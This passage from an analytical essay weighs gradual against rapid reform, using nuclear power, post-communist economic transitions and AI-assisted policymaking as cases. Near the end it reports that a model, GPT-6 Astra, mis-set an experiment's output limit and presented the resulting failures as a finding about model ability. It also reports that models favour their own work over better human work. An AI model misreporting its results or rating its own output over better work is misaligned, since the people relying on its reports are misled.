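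Long construction times also meant that utilities kept ordering plants before they had learned from the earlier ones. Suppose a plant takes eight years to build, a flaw in its design takes two more years to appear, and utilities order ten plants a year. By the time the flaw is discovered, utilities have ordered 100 plants with it, of which 20 are running and 80 are under construction. If smaller plants took only two years to build, utilities would have ordered 40 before discovering the flaw. Each plant would also be a smaller investment, so abandoning or repairing one would cost less.

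Something similar happened in Britain, which had opened the world's first grid-scale nuclear power station at Calder Hall in 1956. Works in Progress' *Why British nuclear flopped* describes how the government gave a small group of engineers sweeping power and enormous resources. In 1965 the government chose a new type of reactor, the advanced gas-cooled reactor, based on a prototype about a twentieth of the size. By 1970 Britain had ordered five stations of this type from several companies, each with its own version of the design. The first two produced electricity in 1976. Dungeness B, which had been ordered first, produced none until 1983.

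Expected demand for electricity encouraged such commitments. Collingridge described a "hedging circle" in which planners fear shortages and build large plants just in case. Consumers then use more electricity because it is plentiful, which seems to confirm the forecast. The planners account for the losses from building too little but mostly overlook those from building the wrong thing.

The American system of protection faced its hardest test at Three Mile Island, Pennsylvania, in March 1979. Maintenance workers accidentally cut off the water to one of the reactor's two cooling loops. The reactor shut down as intended, but a relief valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. The instruments indicated that the valve had closed. The operators thought the reactor held too much water, so they turned off the emergency supply. More than two hours passed before they understood what was happening,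 and part of the core melted.

The containment building trapped most of the radioactivity, and people living within 50 miles received, on average, less than 1 per cent of their normal yearly dose from natural sources. Regulators also learned that they had concentrated on rare and spectacular failures, such as a complete break in the largest cooling pipe, and had given too little attention to stuck valves and confused operators. The accident was a financial disaster for the utility that owned the plant, but for public health, trial and error worked as Morone and Woodhouse hoped, because a serious mistake taught a great deal and did little harm.

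The accident at Chernobyl in 1986 shows what happens without such protection. The Soviet reactor had no containment building of the Western kind. Its control rods, which should have stopped the reaction, could briefly speed it up when they first entered the core. Soviet specialists had seen this effect during tests at another plant in 1983, but the operators at Chernobyl did not know how dangerous it was. Popper's premise about complaints also applies to technical knowledge, since secrecy kept the warning from the people who needed it.

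France is the best counterexample to Collingridge's argument. From 1974 it built dozens of large reactors, all inflexible by his criteria, and within about fifteen years it was getting most of its electricity from them. It used an American design that already worked, and built it in long standard series so that lessons from one plant carried over to the next. But standard plants can share a fault. In late 2021 inspectors found cracks in the safety pipework of a reactor that had been running since the 1990s, and then in others of similar design. For part of 2022 more than half of the country's reactors were out of service, some because of the cracks and others for ordinary maintenance.

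Smaller units and more varied designs would have made nuclear mistakes cheaper, but electricity from small reactors has usually cost more. In 2023 an American company, NuScale, and a group of Utah utilities cancelled a planned plant made of small reactors after its expected price rose sharply. Caution also does harm. An article from the Cato Institute points out that a country that gives up nuclear power is likely to rely on fossil fuels, and smoke from burning coal kills people every year even without accidents. *Democracy and the Nuclear Stalemate*, in The New Atlantis, complains that people have had the same argument about nuclear safety for fifty years, with no fundamental redesign of the technology since the 1970s. Collingridge would probably have seen this as an example of entrenchment.

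Regulators cannot learn from experience alone when a reactor is safe enough. If reactors run for a total of *n* years without a meltdown, statisticians can be 95 per cent confident only that each reactor's yearly chance of a meltdown is below about 3/*n*. To show that it is below one in 10,000, a country with 100 reactors would have to run them for 300 years without a meltdown and without changing the design. Engineers therefore have to calculate the risk from how often valves, pumps and people fail, and Three Mile Island showed that these calculations can leave out something important.

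### When the first failure is the last

Protected trial and error works only if someone survives the failure and can learn from it. Before the first atomic bomb test, in July 1945, physicists on the Manhattan Project considered whether the explosion might set fire to the atmosphere. They couldn't test this on a small part of the atmosphere, because the fire would either go out or spread everywhere. They relied on calculations, which correctly showed that the air would lose heat too quickly to keep burning.

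Nine years later, American physicists badly miscalculated another test. They expected a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll to release the energy of about 6 million tonnes of TNT. It released 15 million, because one form of the lithium in the bomb reacted when they had assumed it would take almost no part. Fallout reached inhabited islands and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. The physicists could correct this error before the next test, but a similar error about the atmosphere in 1945 would have left nobody alive to correct it.

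Taking smaller steps doesn't solve this problem if every step carries a risk of unrecoverable failure. If the risk is 1 per cent per step, the chance of failure within 100 steps is about 63 per cent, and until it happens every step looks like further evidence of safety. Some researchers fear such a failure from advanced AI, though others dispute it. A government facing such a risk can test the parts separately, look for similar cases that did less harm, and ask people who gain nothing from the project to look for errors in the calculations. It can also decide not to go ahead. In each case it has to rely on theory, which Popper and Lindblom both hoped to need as little as possible.

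## What rapid and gradual reform did after communism

By 1989, no country had finished turning a planned economy into a market economy, so the governments that replaced communist rule in Eastern Europe had to rely heavily on theory. Under planning, the state owned most firms, and officials decided what they produced and at what price. Nearly thirty countries abandoned this system at different speeds, and their economic advisers argued about speed in terms close to Popper's. This was the largest practical test of the dispute, but it is hard to interpret because countries chose their own speeds, often for reasons that also affected the results.

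### The case for speed

Jeffrey Sachs, a Harvard economist, advised the Polish opposition movement Solidarity in 1989 and later the Russian government. He and his colleague David Lipton argued for what journalists called shock therapy. Lipton and Sachs (1990) described the transition as "a seamless web", in which each reform depends on the others. For example, a steelworks might buy coal at a tenth of the world price, while a bakery has to sell bread for less than the flour costs. If the government cuts off cheap credit before it frees prices, the bakery will close and the steelworks will survive, regardless of which is more useful. But if it frees prices and keeps printing money, prices will keep rising.

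They also thought that partial reform encourages plunder. Hungary and Poland had allowed private trading firms in the 1980s while the state still fixed many prices. Managers of state factories set up their own trading firms, sold them scarce goods at the official price and resold the goods on the black market. Managers who profit from partial reform in this way have a strong reason to oppose further reform.

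Advocates of rapid reform argued that a new government has public support only briefly. Unless it acts at once, they argued, workers, managers and officials in declining industries will organise to block the reforms. Sachs later added Fernandez and Rodrik's point that voters may keep a reform they would have rejected beforehand.

Sachs (1994), in *Shock Therapy in Poland*, argued that this was not utopian engineering, because Lenin had wanted a world that had never existed, while Poland was copying institutions that already worked in Western Europe. Leszek Balcerowicz, the minister in charge of the Polish reforms, made the same point when he said, "We are too poor to experiment." This partly answers Popper's premise about experience. Western Europeans knew how to live in a market economy, but nobody knew how to convert a planned economy into one. Sachs thought that a government could stop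 extreme inflation within a year and change the economic system in about five, but that moving workers out of heavy industry would take one or two decades.

### Murrell's case for going slowly

The economist Peter Murrell argued against rapid reform, drawing on Popper and two conservative writers, Edmund Burke, who attacked the French Revolution, and the English philosopher Michael Oakeshott. In *An Antidote to Shock Therapy*, he borrows Oakeshott's distinction between technical knowledge, which fits in a textbook, and practical knowledge, which people gain only by doing something. A parliament can translate a German bankruptcy law in a few weeks, but the country's judges have never handled a bankruptcy. Foreign advisers know how German courts work but very little about the local ones. A sudden change makes much of a country's practical knowledge useless before anyone has acquired the practical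 knowledge that the new system requires.

Murrell thought the rapid reformers resembled Popper's utopian engineers, since they started from the end result they wanted, cleared away old institutions and welcomed irreversible steps. He proposed keeping some of the old controls on state firms for a while and concentrating on helping people start private ones. The government could sell the state firms later, once the country had buyers with money and experience.

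He conceded that his argument holds only if existing arrangements serve people's welfare at least a little. If they don't, even a gamble with poor odds on a new system may be worth taking. Dror set a similar condition, that present results be tolerable, and Poland hardly met it in late 1989, when prices rose by more than half in a month.

Murrell's favourite warning against rapid reform was East Germany, which adopted West Germany's currency in July 1990 and its laws that October. Industrial output roughly halved within months, which he called the largest economic disaster in postwar Europe. But the two governments had also converted East German wages at one mark to one, which made many factories too expensive to run. Western Germany then sent enormous sums to support the people who lost their jobs. The collapse shows that rapid reform can go badly wrong, but it is weaker evidence of what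 the same reform would have done at a realistic exchange rate.

### Poland from 1990

Poland's big step was smaller than it looked, because the communists had already made several reforms. According to Murrell's *What is Shock Therapy?* (1993), they had let private firms compete in every field since the end of 1988 and had freed 60 per cent of prices by the middle of 1989. On 1 January 1990 the new government tightened credit, raised the central bank's interest rate from 7 to 36 per cent a month, removed almost all restrictions on trade and heavily taxed wage increases. It also cut spending enough to run a budget surplus.

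Inflation fell from 54 per cent a month in October 1989 to about 4 per cent by mid-1990, and goods returned to the shops. Industrial production fell by nearly 30 per cent. EconoSpeak (2017), an economics blog, puts that year's fall in total output at 7 per cent. Registered unemployment reached about 15 per cent, though household surveys suggested it was closer to 10. Growth resumed in 1992, earlier than anywhere else in the region.

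Some of the recorded hardship came from the way statisticians measured incomes. Suppose a worker earns 100 zlotys and meat officially costs 10 zlotys a kilo. On paper she can afford 10 kilos, but the shops run out and she gets 6 after hours of queueing. If the price then rises to 16, her recorded real wage falls by more than a third, yet she can buy slightly more meat than before and doesn't have to queue. Lipton and Sachs had warned of this effect. The effect does not explain the closed factories or the unemployment.

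The government soon retreated from parts of the programme. From the summer of 1990 it gave farmers and state firms more credit, and in August 1991 it raised the average tariff from 5 to 18 per cent. It sold large firms slowly, after bargaining with their managers and workers. Murrell concludes that Polish society rescued the reforms from the shock therapists. He cites a survey suggesting that the sudden opening to imports hurt new private manufacturers more than it pushed state firms to change. Sachs considers policy in those years fairly consistent, with only privatisation slowing down. In 1993 voters removed the parties that had come out of Solidarity, but the parties that replaced them kept most of the reforms.

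Both descriptions fit the record, and neither supports a simple rule. Poland changed its monetary and trade policies in one large step, then corrected what went wrong in smaller ones, much as in Callander's model of a search that starts far from its target. It could make these corrections because critics could speak and voters could change the government.

### Russia from 1992

Russia tried to do more at once, with less preparation. In January 1992 President Boris Yeltsin's government freed most prices, which more than tripled within the month. The government hoped to close a budget gap of 19 per cent of national output almost immediately. It also introduced a value-added tax of 28 per cent, although the International Monetary Fund recommends spending several years preparing for such a tax. In its first three months the tax raised half of what firms owed.

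The real value of the money supply fell by about 70 per cent in those months. Managers were supposed to respond by cutting costs and finding customers who could pay, but Murrell describes how they kept delivering to their old customers and let the unpaid bills pile up. A well-run factory could then fail because its customers owed it money, so the directors of good and bad firms united against the policy. By the second quarter the government was lending to firms again, and later in the year the central bank created money on a huge scale.

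The break-up of the Soviet Union made inflation harder to stop. Fifteen new countries each had a central bank that could issue credit in roubles. A country that did so got the whole benefit of the spending, while all fifteen shared the resulting inflation. In late 1994 Russian prices were still rising by about 10 per cent a month, or more than 200 per cent a year.

*Is the Transition to the Market Too Important* reports that, by official figures, the Russian economy at the end of 1996 was about half its 1989 size, but adds that the 1989 figure was too high. Output was already falling steeply in 1991, before the reforms started, so they cannot have caused the entire decline.

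The rise in deaths is harder to dispute. Life expectancy for Russian men fell from 64 years in 1990 to 57 in 1994, according to the newsletter Racket News. In Poland it dipped slightly in 1991 and was higher in 1994 than in 1990. In 2009 David Stuckler, Lawrence King and Martin McKee reported in The Lancet that, across post-communist countries, mass privatisation was associated with a rise of about 13 per cent in the death rate of working-age men. John Earle and Scott Gehlbach reanalysed the data and found that the link disappeared after modest changes to the method. Other economists attributed much of the rise to the end of Mikhail Gorbachev's campaign against alcohol, which had kept many heavy drinkers alive in the late 1980s. Nobody has established how many of the men who died would have lived if Russia had reformed more slowly.

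Defenders of shock therapy said that Russia never really applied it, because the government gave up within months. Murrell answered that Yeltsin had a free hand for a year, and that a policy which cannot survive such favourable conditions has failed. He has a point, since a reform strategy has to take political constraints into account. But he credits Poland's success to its retreat from shock therapy and blames Russia's failure on the shock, even though both governments retreated. Each side could explain both countries' results with its own theory, which Popper would have seen as a sign of weakness in both theories.

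### China's two prices

China began its reforms in 1978 without a design for the final system. Some villages let each household farm its own plot and keep whatever it grew beyond a quota. Harvests improved, and the leadership allowed the practice to spread. It spread very fast, from about 1 per cent of farm households in 1979 to nearly all of them by the end of 1983.

In industry the government kept the plan and let a market grow beside it. Suppose planners require a mill to deliver 100 tonnes of steel a year to a tractor factory at 500 yuan a tonne. Dual-track pricing then works like this:

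1. The mill must still deliver its 100 tonnes at 500 yuan.
2. It may sell anything beyond that to anyone, at whatever price they will pay, say 900 yuan.
3. An extra tonne costs 700 yuan to make. The mill would lose 200 yuan on it at the planned price but earns 200 at the market price, so it expands.
4. The planners leave the quota at 100 tonnes. If the mill grows by 10 per cent a year, the quota covers only 39 per cent of its output after ten years.
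5. Once most steel changes hands at market prices, the government can abolish the planned price with little disruption.

If the government had freed all prices on the first day, the tractor factory would have paid 40,000 yuan a year more for the same steel and would have fought the reform. Under two prices, the factory loses nothing, and the mill still faces the market price when it decides whether to make another tonne, which is the decision that matters for efficiency. In *Reform without Losers*, Lau, Qian and Roland interpret the cheap quota as a hidden lump-sum payment, a fixed transfer that compensates the potential losers without changing anyone's incentive to produce more.

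The method needs a state strong enough to enforce the plan, because the mill would rather sell its first 100 tonnes for 900 yuan too. *Pareto-Improving Economic Reforms through Dual-Track Liberalization* makes continued enforcement of the plan a condition of success. The Soviet Union also allowed some trade outside the plan in the late 1980s, but its government was losing the power to enforce deliveries. Suppliers sent materials to whoever paid more, and state factories ran short.

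Two prices also give anyone who can buy at the lower one a reason to resell at the higher. An official who controls the tractor factory's steel can resell it and pocket up to 40,000 yuan. Bramall argues that such trades created a class of people who grew rich from their connections, and that much of China's inequality of wealth began with these trades. Lipton and Sachs had condemned the same practice in Hungary and Poland. It did not stop the reforms in China, but anger at profiteering officials helped bring protesters onto the streets in 1989, and the army killed many of them.

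China therefore followed only part of Popper's advice. The scholars who praised piecemeal engineering at Wuhan in 1987 included two members of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, Fan Dainian and Du Ruji. According to The National Interest, they protected themselves by citing Popper's Marxist credentials. The reforms were already nine years old, so Popper had not inspired them, though he gave them a respectable name.

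China's economy grew by around 10 per cent a year from 1978. Sachs denied that this counted against shock therapy. More than 70 per cent of Chinese workers were peasants in 1978, and only 18 per cent worked for state enterprises. In Russia in 1992, about 90 per cent worked for state enterprises, including state farms. China could move peasants into new factories while leaving the old ones as they were, but Russia had to find nearly all the workers for new firms in the state sector. Murrell thought China had started with the worse conditions, because communist leaders were still in charge.

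Vietnam, like China, was a poor farming country under communist rule. It freed most prices all at once in 1989, before Poland did, and it also grew without a slump. This suggests that China's success owed a good deal to its starting point, although Vietnam reformed its state firms slowly.

### Separating speed from everything else

A simple comparison of fast and slow reformers can mislead. Suppose ten countries close to Western markets each lose 20 per cent of their output however fast they reform, and ten with a heavier Soviet inheritance each lose 45 per cent. Eight of the first group reform quickly, but only two of the second do. The fast reformers lose 25 per cent on average and the slow ones 40 per cent, even though speed makes no difference to any country's loss.

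War distorts the comparison in a similar way. Georgia lost more than two thirds of its output in the early 1990s, when it also had a civil war and two separatist conflicts. In a study that leaves out the fighting, the damage it caused will look like an effect of Georgia's slow reforms.

In *Shock Therapy Versus Gradualism*, Popov (2000) tried to separate these influences statistically in 28 economies. Differences in starting conditions, such as the level of development and distortions in industry and trade, explained more than 60 per cent of the variation in performance. After he controlled for these, the extent of liberalisation (freeing prices and trade) had no statistically significant effect. When he added inflation and the strength of state institutions, he could explain more than 85 per cent of the variation. He concluded that speed was a secondary issue and that both sides of the debate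 had overlooked institutions.

That last result deserves some caution because Popov measured a state's strength partly by how well it kept up its revenue as a share of output. A collapsing economy is hard to tax, so weak revenue may be partly a result of the slump. Low inflation was also one of the shock therapists' goals, so Popov's study counts against rapid liberalisation as a cure by itself, but not against stopping inflation quickly.

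Popov's *Shock Therapy versus Gradualism Reconsidered* (2007) examined the slump and the recovery separately. It found that faster liberalisation did harm during the slump, to the extent that political circumstances had determined its speed, but that further liberalisation helped growth during the recovery. By 2004–05 several slow reformers, among them Belarus, Uzbekistan and Turkmenistan, had passed their 1989 output, as had Poland and other central European countries. But Turkmenistan had gas to export, Belarus bought Russian energy cheaply, and their governments gave outsiders little chance to check the figures.

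Researchers disagree about which countries reformed quickly. Sachs counted Slovenia among the radical reformers, while many others cite it as a successful gradualist. Poland freed prices quickly but privatised slowly, and a single score for speed hides that difference, which matters most here. In "Does Reform Work?" (2011), Jan Babecký and Nauro Campos collected more than 300 estimates of reform's effect on growth from 43 studies. About a third showed a significant benefit, a third significant harm, and the rest no clear effect. The harm tended to appear before the benefits.

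### What governments could take back

Poland could raise its tariffs again within two years, and Russia could resume lending to its factories within months. But reversing a policy does not undo its effects. Fixing prices again, for example, would not have restored the savings that Russian families lost when prices jumped in 1992.

Some old arrangements were hard to rebuild. The communist countries had traded through a joint system of planned exchange, which they dropped abruptly in early 1991. Trade collapsed, and governments began to arrange barter deals again. Hungary, for example, agreed to swap $100 million worth of food and buses for Soviet raw materials.

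Mass privatisation was the hardest step to reverse, as its supporters intended, so that communists could never restore the old system. Russia gave its citizens vouchers to exchange for shares, and workers and managers received many shares in their own firms. In two years it privatised about 80,000 small enterprises and 20,000 medium and large ones. A government that sells firms one at a time can change the rules after a bad sale, even if it cannot easily take back the firm. Russia privatised so quickly that it lost most of its chances to make such changes before it had reliable courts or rules to protect small shareholders.

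In 1995 the Russian government pledged shares in some of its most valuable oil and metal companies to banks in return for loans. It did not repay the loans, and well-connected bankers acquired the companies cheaply. The state later took back much of one oil company, Yukos. It arrested the owner and then auctioned the main business, which ended up with a state oil company. Citizens who had held vouchers got nothing from this.

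Poland started its own mass privatisation only in 1995, and included just over 500 firms. According to Murrell, Sachs warned in 1991 that Poland would lose its early gains unless it privatised quickly and on a vast scale. But by 1995 the economy had been growing for three years, largely because Poles had started so many new businesses. Grzegorz Kolodko, the finance minister at the time, later said it was naive to believe that shock therapy could introduce a market economy. In *Ten Years of Postsocialist Transition*, Kolodko (2000) calls the transition a lengthy process.

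The experience of the three countries does not show that one size of reform is always best. Poland's record supports a large first step against extreme inflation, when prices can rise by half in a month and the government can still adjust interest rates and tariffs afterwards. The case for selling thousands of firms as quickly is much weaker, because the sales were almost irreversible and Poland grew without them. But slower sales might not have saved Russia, where managers were already stripping state firms of their assets before the sales.

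## Whether capable AI removes the need for small steps

The reformers of 1990 had to guess how a planned economy would respond to their reforms. A government attempting something similar today could first have AI systems read every law, budget and set of company accounts in the country. Lindblom thought such help would never be enough. He wrote in 1979 that no person, committee or research team could complete the analysis of a complex problem, "even with all the resources of modern electronic computation", because it involves too many values, too many possible policies and too many consequences in an uncertain future. A leading supercomputer of the time did about 160 million calculations a second, and a phone now does thousands of times as many.

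Computing power helps with only some of the obstacles he had in mind. AI has greatly eased the limit on how much information people can process, and part of their difficulty in predicting consequences. It has done much less about the other three obstacles: some of the data people need do not exist yet, people disagree about values, and those affected by a plan change their behaviour in response to it.

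### Reading everything

An AI model can read in minutes the federal budget and hearings that Lindblom thought too much for anyone to grasp. It can also consider far more policies than his official could. A program that assessed one combination per second would need 113 days to assess all 9,765,625 combinations of the official's ten instruments. A thousand copies would need less than three hours, but with twenty instruments they would need about 3,000 years. However, the model doesn't have to examine every combination to do better than an official who considers 20 of them.

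In 2025 Henry Farrell, Alison Gopnik, Cosma Shalizi and James Evans argued that large AI models are best understood as cultural and social technologies, comparable to libraries, markets and bureaucracies. A 2026 essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute builds on this, arguing that markets and bureaucracies let people act together by compressing what they know into prices, statistics and categories, and that AI models compress text in a similar way. The essay accepts that this eases Lindblom's problem. For example, paperwork in a Nebraska field office may prove valuable once someone combines it with statistics from Florida and national data held near Washington.

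Any compression loses information. Developers train models to do well on average, which means accepting worse results in rare cases, and a model's output may not show that a case is rare. The essay cites Daniel Berliner's work on public comments about draft rules, in which he finds that language models are good at sorting comments into broad themes but bad at identifying the rare comment that contains something new.

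If the housing agency had asked for comments on its monthly earnings reports, it might have received 10,000. The minister would learn from an AI summary that most people disliked the extra paperwork, and she might never hear about the payroll clerk who pointed out that some firms issue payslips late. This danger depends partly on how the agency uses the model. The agency could have the model go through the comments one at a time and list every factual claim that the drafters had not considered, which no official has time to do.

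### Forecasting as well as the professionals

The forecasting website Metaculus runs tournaments that compare AI bots with professional forecasters, who are people with strong records of accuracy. It combines the forecasts of the ten best bots into one team forecast, does the same for ten professionals, and scores the two teams against each other. A score of zero means the bots did as well as the professionals, and a negative score means they did worse.

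| Season | Bot team's average score per question |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 |

Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that the summer gap was far too small to distinguish from chance. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot. Adding more bots did not help. A combined forecast from all 274 scored about −12, presumably because most of the extra bots were weaker.

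Other evidence supports this conclusion. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute published *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, which compares AI with people who have exceptional forecasting records. Robert de Neufville, who works with an AI forecasting company, wrote in 2025 that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters on social and political questions. In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), he says that they are now close.

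A government can therefore quickly get forecasts about as good as those of the best professionals, on thousands of questions at once. But the questions in these tournaments are unlike most questions about reform. Typical ones in the spring were how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in three months, and whether OpenAI would file to sell shares to the public by a certain date. They had clear answers within months, and forecasters could look at many similar past events. Philip Tetlock's earlier research found that experts' accuracy on political questions declined towards chance about five years ahead, so forecasts that match the best people's are of limited use for a reform that takes a decade.

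Metaculus tells its own bots to put extra weight on the status quo, because "the world changes slowly most of the time". This is sensible advice for forecasting Tesla's deliveries, but it is much less useful to a government that is about to replace its pension system and needs to forecast the effects of a rapid change.

ForecastBench also shows forecasters the market price for some of its questions. *The copier line*, an analysis of the results, finds that 442 of 527 forecasters scored worse than the price they were shown and that none demonstrably beat it. For these questions, the price already reflected much of the useful knowledge. No such price exists for the effects of an untried institution. A government could set up a betting market on those effects, but traders would have little evidence to base their bets on.

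Policy forecasts are also hard to check. A government choosing between ten pension schemes wants a forecast for each, but it will adopt at most one scheme, so at least nine of the forecasts can never be scored. A correct forecast can also mislead. Evictions might be high in cities that freeze rents because cities tend to do so when tenants are already in trouble. A forecast of high evictions in those cities would then be correct even if the freeze itself reduced evictions.

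### Data that nobody has yet

Popper's premise about experience applies to AI systems as much as to people. An AI system could have read every file in Poland's ministries in 1989 without learning how many Poles would start businesses over the next five years, because few of them had yet had the chance to start one.

De Neufville used to doubt that language models could produce insights near the frontier of human knowledge, but changed his mind once they began to solve important open problems in mathematics. That success may not extend to predicting the effects of an unprecedented institution. A mathematical problem usually comes with everything needed to solve it, whereas the effects of a new pension system depend on facts about people that nobody has observed, and which even a better reasoner would lack.

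Researchers have tried to fill this gap by simulating people. In 2024 Luke Hewitt, Ashwini Ashokkumar, Isaias Ghezae and Robb Willer took 70 survey experiments on representative samples of Americans and had GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, answer as the participants would. The simulated effects had a correlation of 0.85 with the real ones, and 0.90 for unpublished studies, which the model could not have seen in training. The simulation tended to exaggerate the effects, and it was less accurate for field experiments, which measure what people do, than for surveys.

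Predicting individuals is harder. In 2025 Tianyi Peng, Olivier Toubia and colleagues built "digital twins" of particular Americans from long questionnaires those people had completed. In 19 new studies, the twins' answers had a correlation of only about 0.2 with the real people's answers, and varied less from one twin to another than the real answers did from person to person. The twins were more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes and moderate politics. A welfare agency that relied on them would get less accurate predictions for many of the poorer and less educated people it needs to understand.

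Better models will probably improve on these results. But both studies mainly compared simulated answers with what people said or did in short experiments, while a reform can change people's jobs, savings and family lives over many years. A government could run a stricter test by simulating a reform, publishing the predicted effects and comparing them with the results of a trial in one district.

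Some data are missing because governments have discouraged people from producing them. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay describes how authoritarian states suppress open dissent and so lose the data they need to predict unrest. It also cites Maoist China, where provincial statistics exaggerated the harvests. The central authorities took crops based on those figures, and more than 30 million people starved. An AI system that had only those figures would also have overestimated the harvests.

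### Whose values count

Better information can settle some disagreements. Two ministers who both want fewer evictions may stop arguing about a rule once they see a reliable forecast of its effects. But if one cares more about tenants and the other about taxpayers, they may accept the same forecast and still disagree.

AI analysis can hide a choice of this kind. *Governing at the Speed of Change* (2025), a proposal from the American policy research organisation RAND, suggests that AI could find sites for affordable housing that "simultaneously maximize transit use, minimize emissions, and promote health". Sometimes one site is best for all three goals, but usually someone has to decide how much each goal matters. Suppose one site scores 9 out of 10 for transport and 4 for health, and another scores 6 and 8. If the two goals have equal weight, the second site wins by 14 to 13. If transport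 has double weight, the first wins by 22 to 20. A minister who sees only the final ranking may not notice that someone has already made a political decision by choosing the weights.

The Knight First Amendment Institute essay quotes the computer scientist Benjamin Recht as saying that "you can't optimize a trade-off." Politicians also cannot settle the weight of every goal in advance, because new conflicts arise while officials carry out a policy. The essay cites the Work Projects Administration, an American jobs agency of the 1930s, which had to choose between projects that would revive the economy and projects that would immediately help the unemployed. Lindblom similarly argued that people find out what they value by choosing between particular policies.

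AI may still help people reach agreement, which was Lindblom's test of a good policy. In 2024 Michael Henry Tessler, Michiel Bakker and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested a language model as a mediator in discussions of divisive political questions. It read each participant's opinion, drafted a statement for the group and revised it after criticism. Participants preferred its statements to those of human mediators 56 per cent of the time, and the groups were less divided afterwards. The model's advantage was small, and the participants had little to lose by agreeing. People with more at stake, such as a landlord who would lose $5,000 a year under a new housing law, may be harder to persuade.

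An official can also misuse an AI adviser's apparent neutrality. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay warns that models may answer the same question very differently depending on how people phrase it. An official who wants a particular answer can therefore keep rewording the question until he gets it, then present it as neutral analysis.

### When people respond to the plan

Popper called the influence of a prediction on the predicted event the "Oedipus effect", after the Greek king whose father fulfilled a prophecy by trying to prevent it. For example, if a government announces a reliable forecast that flour will run short in March, shoppers will empty the shelves in February. The trade-off between inflation and unemployment broke down in a similar way once people learned to expect inflation.

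AI can look for some of these responses before a government acts. In *The AI Economist* (2020), Stephan Zheng and colleagues simulated a small economy in which workers gathered wood and stone, traded them and built houses, while an AI planner set income taxes. Both the workers and the planner learned from experience. Some workers found they could pay less tax by alternating between high and low incomes. Even so, the planner learned to set taxes that improved the balance between equality and productivity by 16 per cent over those from a well-known economic formula. A finance ministry could use a similar method to find loopholes in a draft tax law.

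But real taxpayers can do the same. Their accountants have access to much the same AI models as the ministry, and they need to find only one important loophole that it missed. Anyone who could save millions this way has a strong reason to keep looking.

Officials respond to plans too. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay describes how China's leaders judged provincial officials partly by economic growth, so the officials inflated their growth figures. If the leaders turn to AI-written reports instead, officials can have their staff write documents designed to get favourable assessments from the AI systems. The essay does not predict which side will gain. A model that performs well on last year's documents may perform worse once people know it is being used to judge them, and analysis done before the system is in use cannot fully measure any such decline.

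### How much larger could the steps be?

Justin Bullock, Samuel Hammond and Séb Krier (2025), whom the Knight First Amendment Institute essay criticises, argue that AI able to match people at every kind of task could overcome the limits on human attention and judgement that make bureaucracies slow and inconsistent. They accept that a government relying on such AI might be harder to understand and leave people less free.

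A more modest version of this case is quite persuasive. Many policy mistakes happen because somebody failed to think of a foreseeable problem. If the housing agency had asked a current AI model to list the ways monthly earnings reports could go wrong, late payslips might well have been on the list. The agency could then have corrected the rule before any household lost money, whereas even the best trial would have exposed 200 households to the mistake.

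AI can also shorten the feedback delay. RAND suggests that AI could alert policymakers when a programme fails to reach the intended people or has unintended effects. The city moving households to a new payment system was willing to expose at most 3,000 of them to an error, so when it took three months to stop a mistake, it could move only 1,000 a month. If AI monitoring cut the delay to a week, the city could move 13,000 a month and finish in under eight months instead of more than eight years. But the city would still have to act on the alert within that week, and monitoring cannot speed up effects that take years to appear, such as that of reading lessons on adult earnings.

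Good forecasts can sometimes replace a trial. In an earlier example, a reform was equally likely to bring 10 units of benefit or 12 units of harm, and a trial on a tenth of the country was worth 4.4. Suppose the government relies on an AI forecast instead of a trial, adopting the reform everywhere only if the forecast favours it. If the forecast is right 80 per cent of the time, this is worth 2.8, which is better than the −1 from adopting the reform without either but worse than the trial. To match the trial, the forecast would have to be right about 95 per cent of the time. If running the trial reduced its value by 2 units, about 76 per cent would be enough. More accurate forecasts therefore strengthen the case for large steps most where trials are slow, expensive or misleading.

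RAND itself does not recommend large steps. It wants AI to compare policies, forecast their effects and monitor the results, while people make the final decisions. Its example is an imaginary county considering low-income housing. The AI system combines housing, health and environmental plans, identifies a need for flood protection and transitional housing, and ranks possible sites. Residents object that its estimate of housing need looks too low and leaves out the county's many domestic workers. The system checks and finds that the economic development plans omit these workers and the school budgets omit their children, so it recommends more sites.

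The example is invented, so it is not evidence that the method works, but it supports Lindblom more than RAND seems to notice. The AI system had read all the official plans, but those plans left out the workers, and the residents acted as the watchdog. If the county had let the system choose a site without asking anyone, the county would have built too few homes despite a very thorough analysis.

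A government that relies on AI analysis also needs AI that can learn from results. In October, the research group Epoch AI tested six models on 11 realistic tasks based on its own work, giving them about as much background as a new employee would get and one attempt at each task (Mantell and Stewart 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). The models did best at well-defined work such as coding and data analysis. They did worse at designing informative experiments and interpreting the results, both of which a government must do to learn from a trial.

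Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that GPT-6 Astra set too low a limit on how much text the models in its experiment could produce. As a result, 22 per cent of the runs gave no answer, and Astra presented this as an important finding about the models' abilities. The same kind of mistake would be serious in a policy trial. A welfare agency might set too short a deadline and conclude that the claimants who missed it were careless.

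This weakness may not last. The two leading models met 65 per cent of Epoch's requirements in October, and Claude Fable 5.2 met 82 per cent in November. But *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of the six models in the November test met the standard for employees on any task. The models also tended to prefer their own work to better work by people, so an agency should not rely on a model to check analysis that the model produced.

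Even if these failings disappear, a government will still need to know how far to trust AI forecasts about its reforms. It cannot learn from tournament scores whether a forecast about a new benefit system is 95 per cent reliable or only 76. It could find out by having the AI predict the result of each trial before it starts and recording how often the AI is right. This would take many trials, since a forecaster that is right only 80 per cent of the time has about a 7 per cent chance of getting at least 19 out of 20 right. With a long enough record on changes to benefit rules, the government could reasonably start to skip trials of similar changes. But it would learn very little from that record about whether to trust the AI's plan for replacing the whole welfare state.

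## What changes when AI systems carry out decisions quickly

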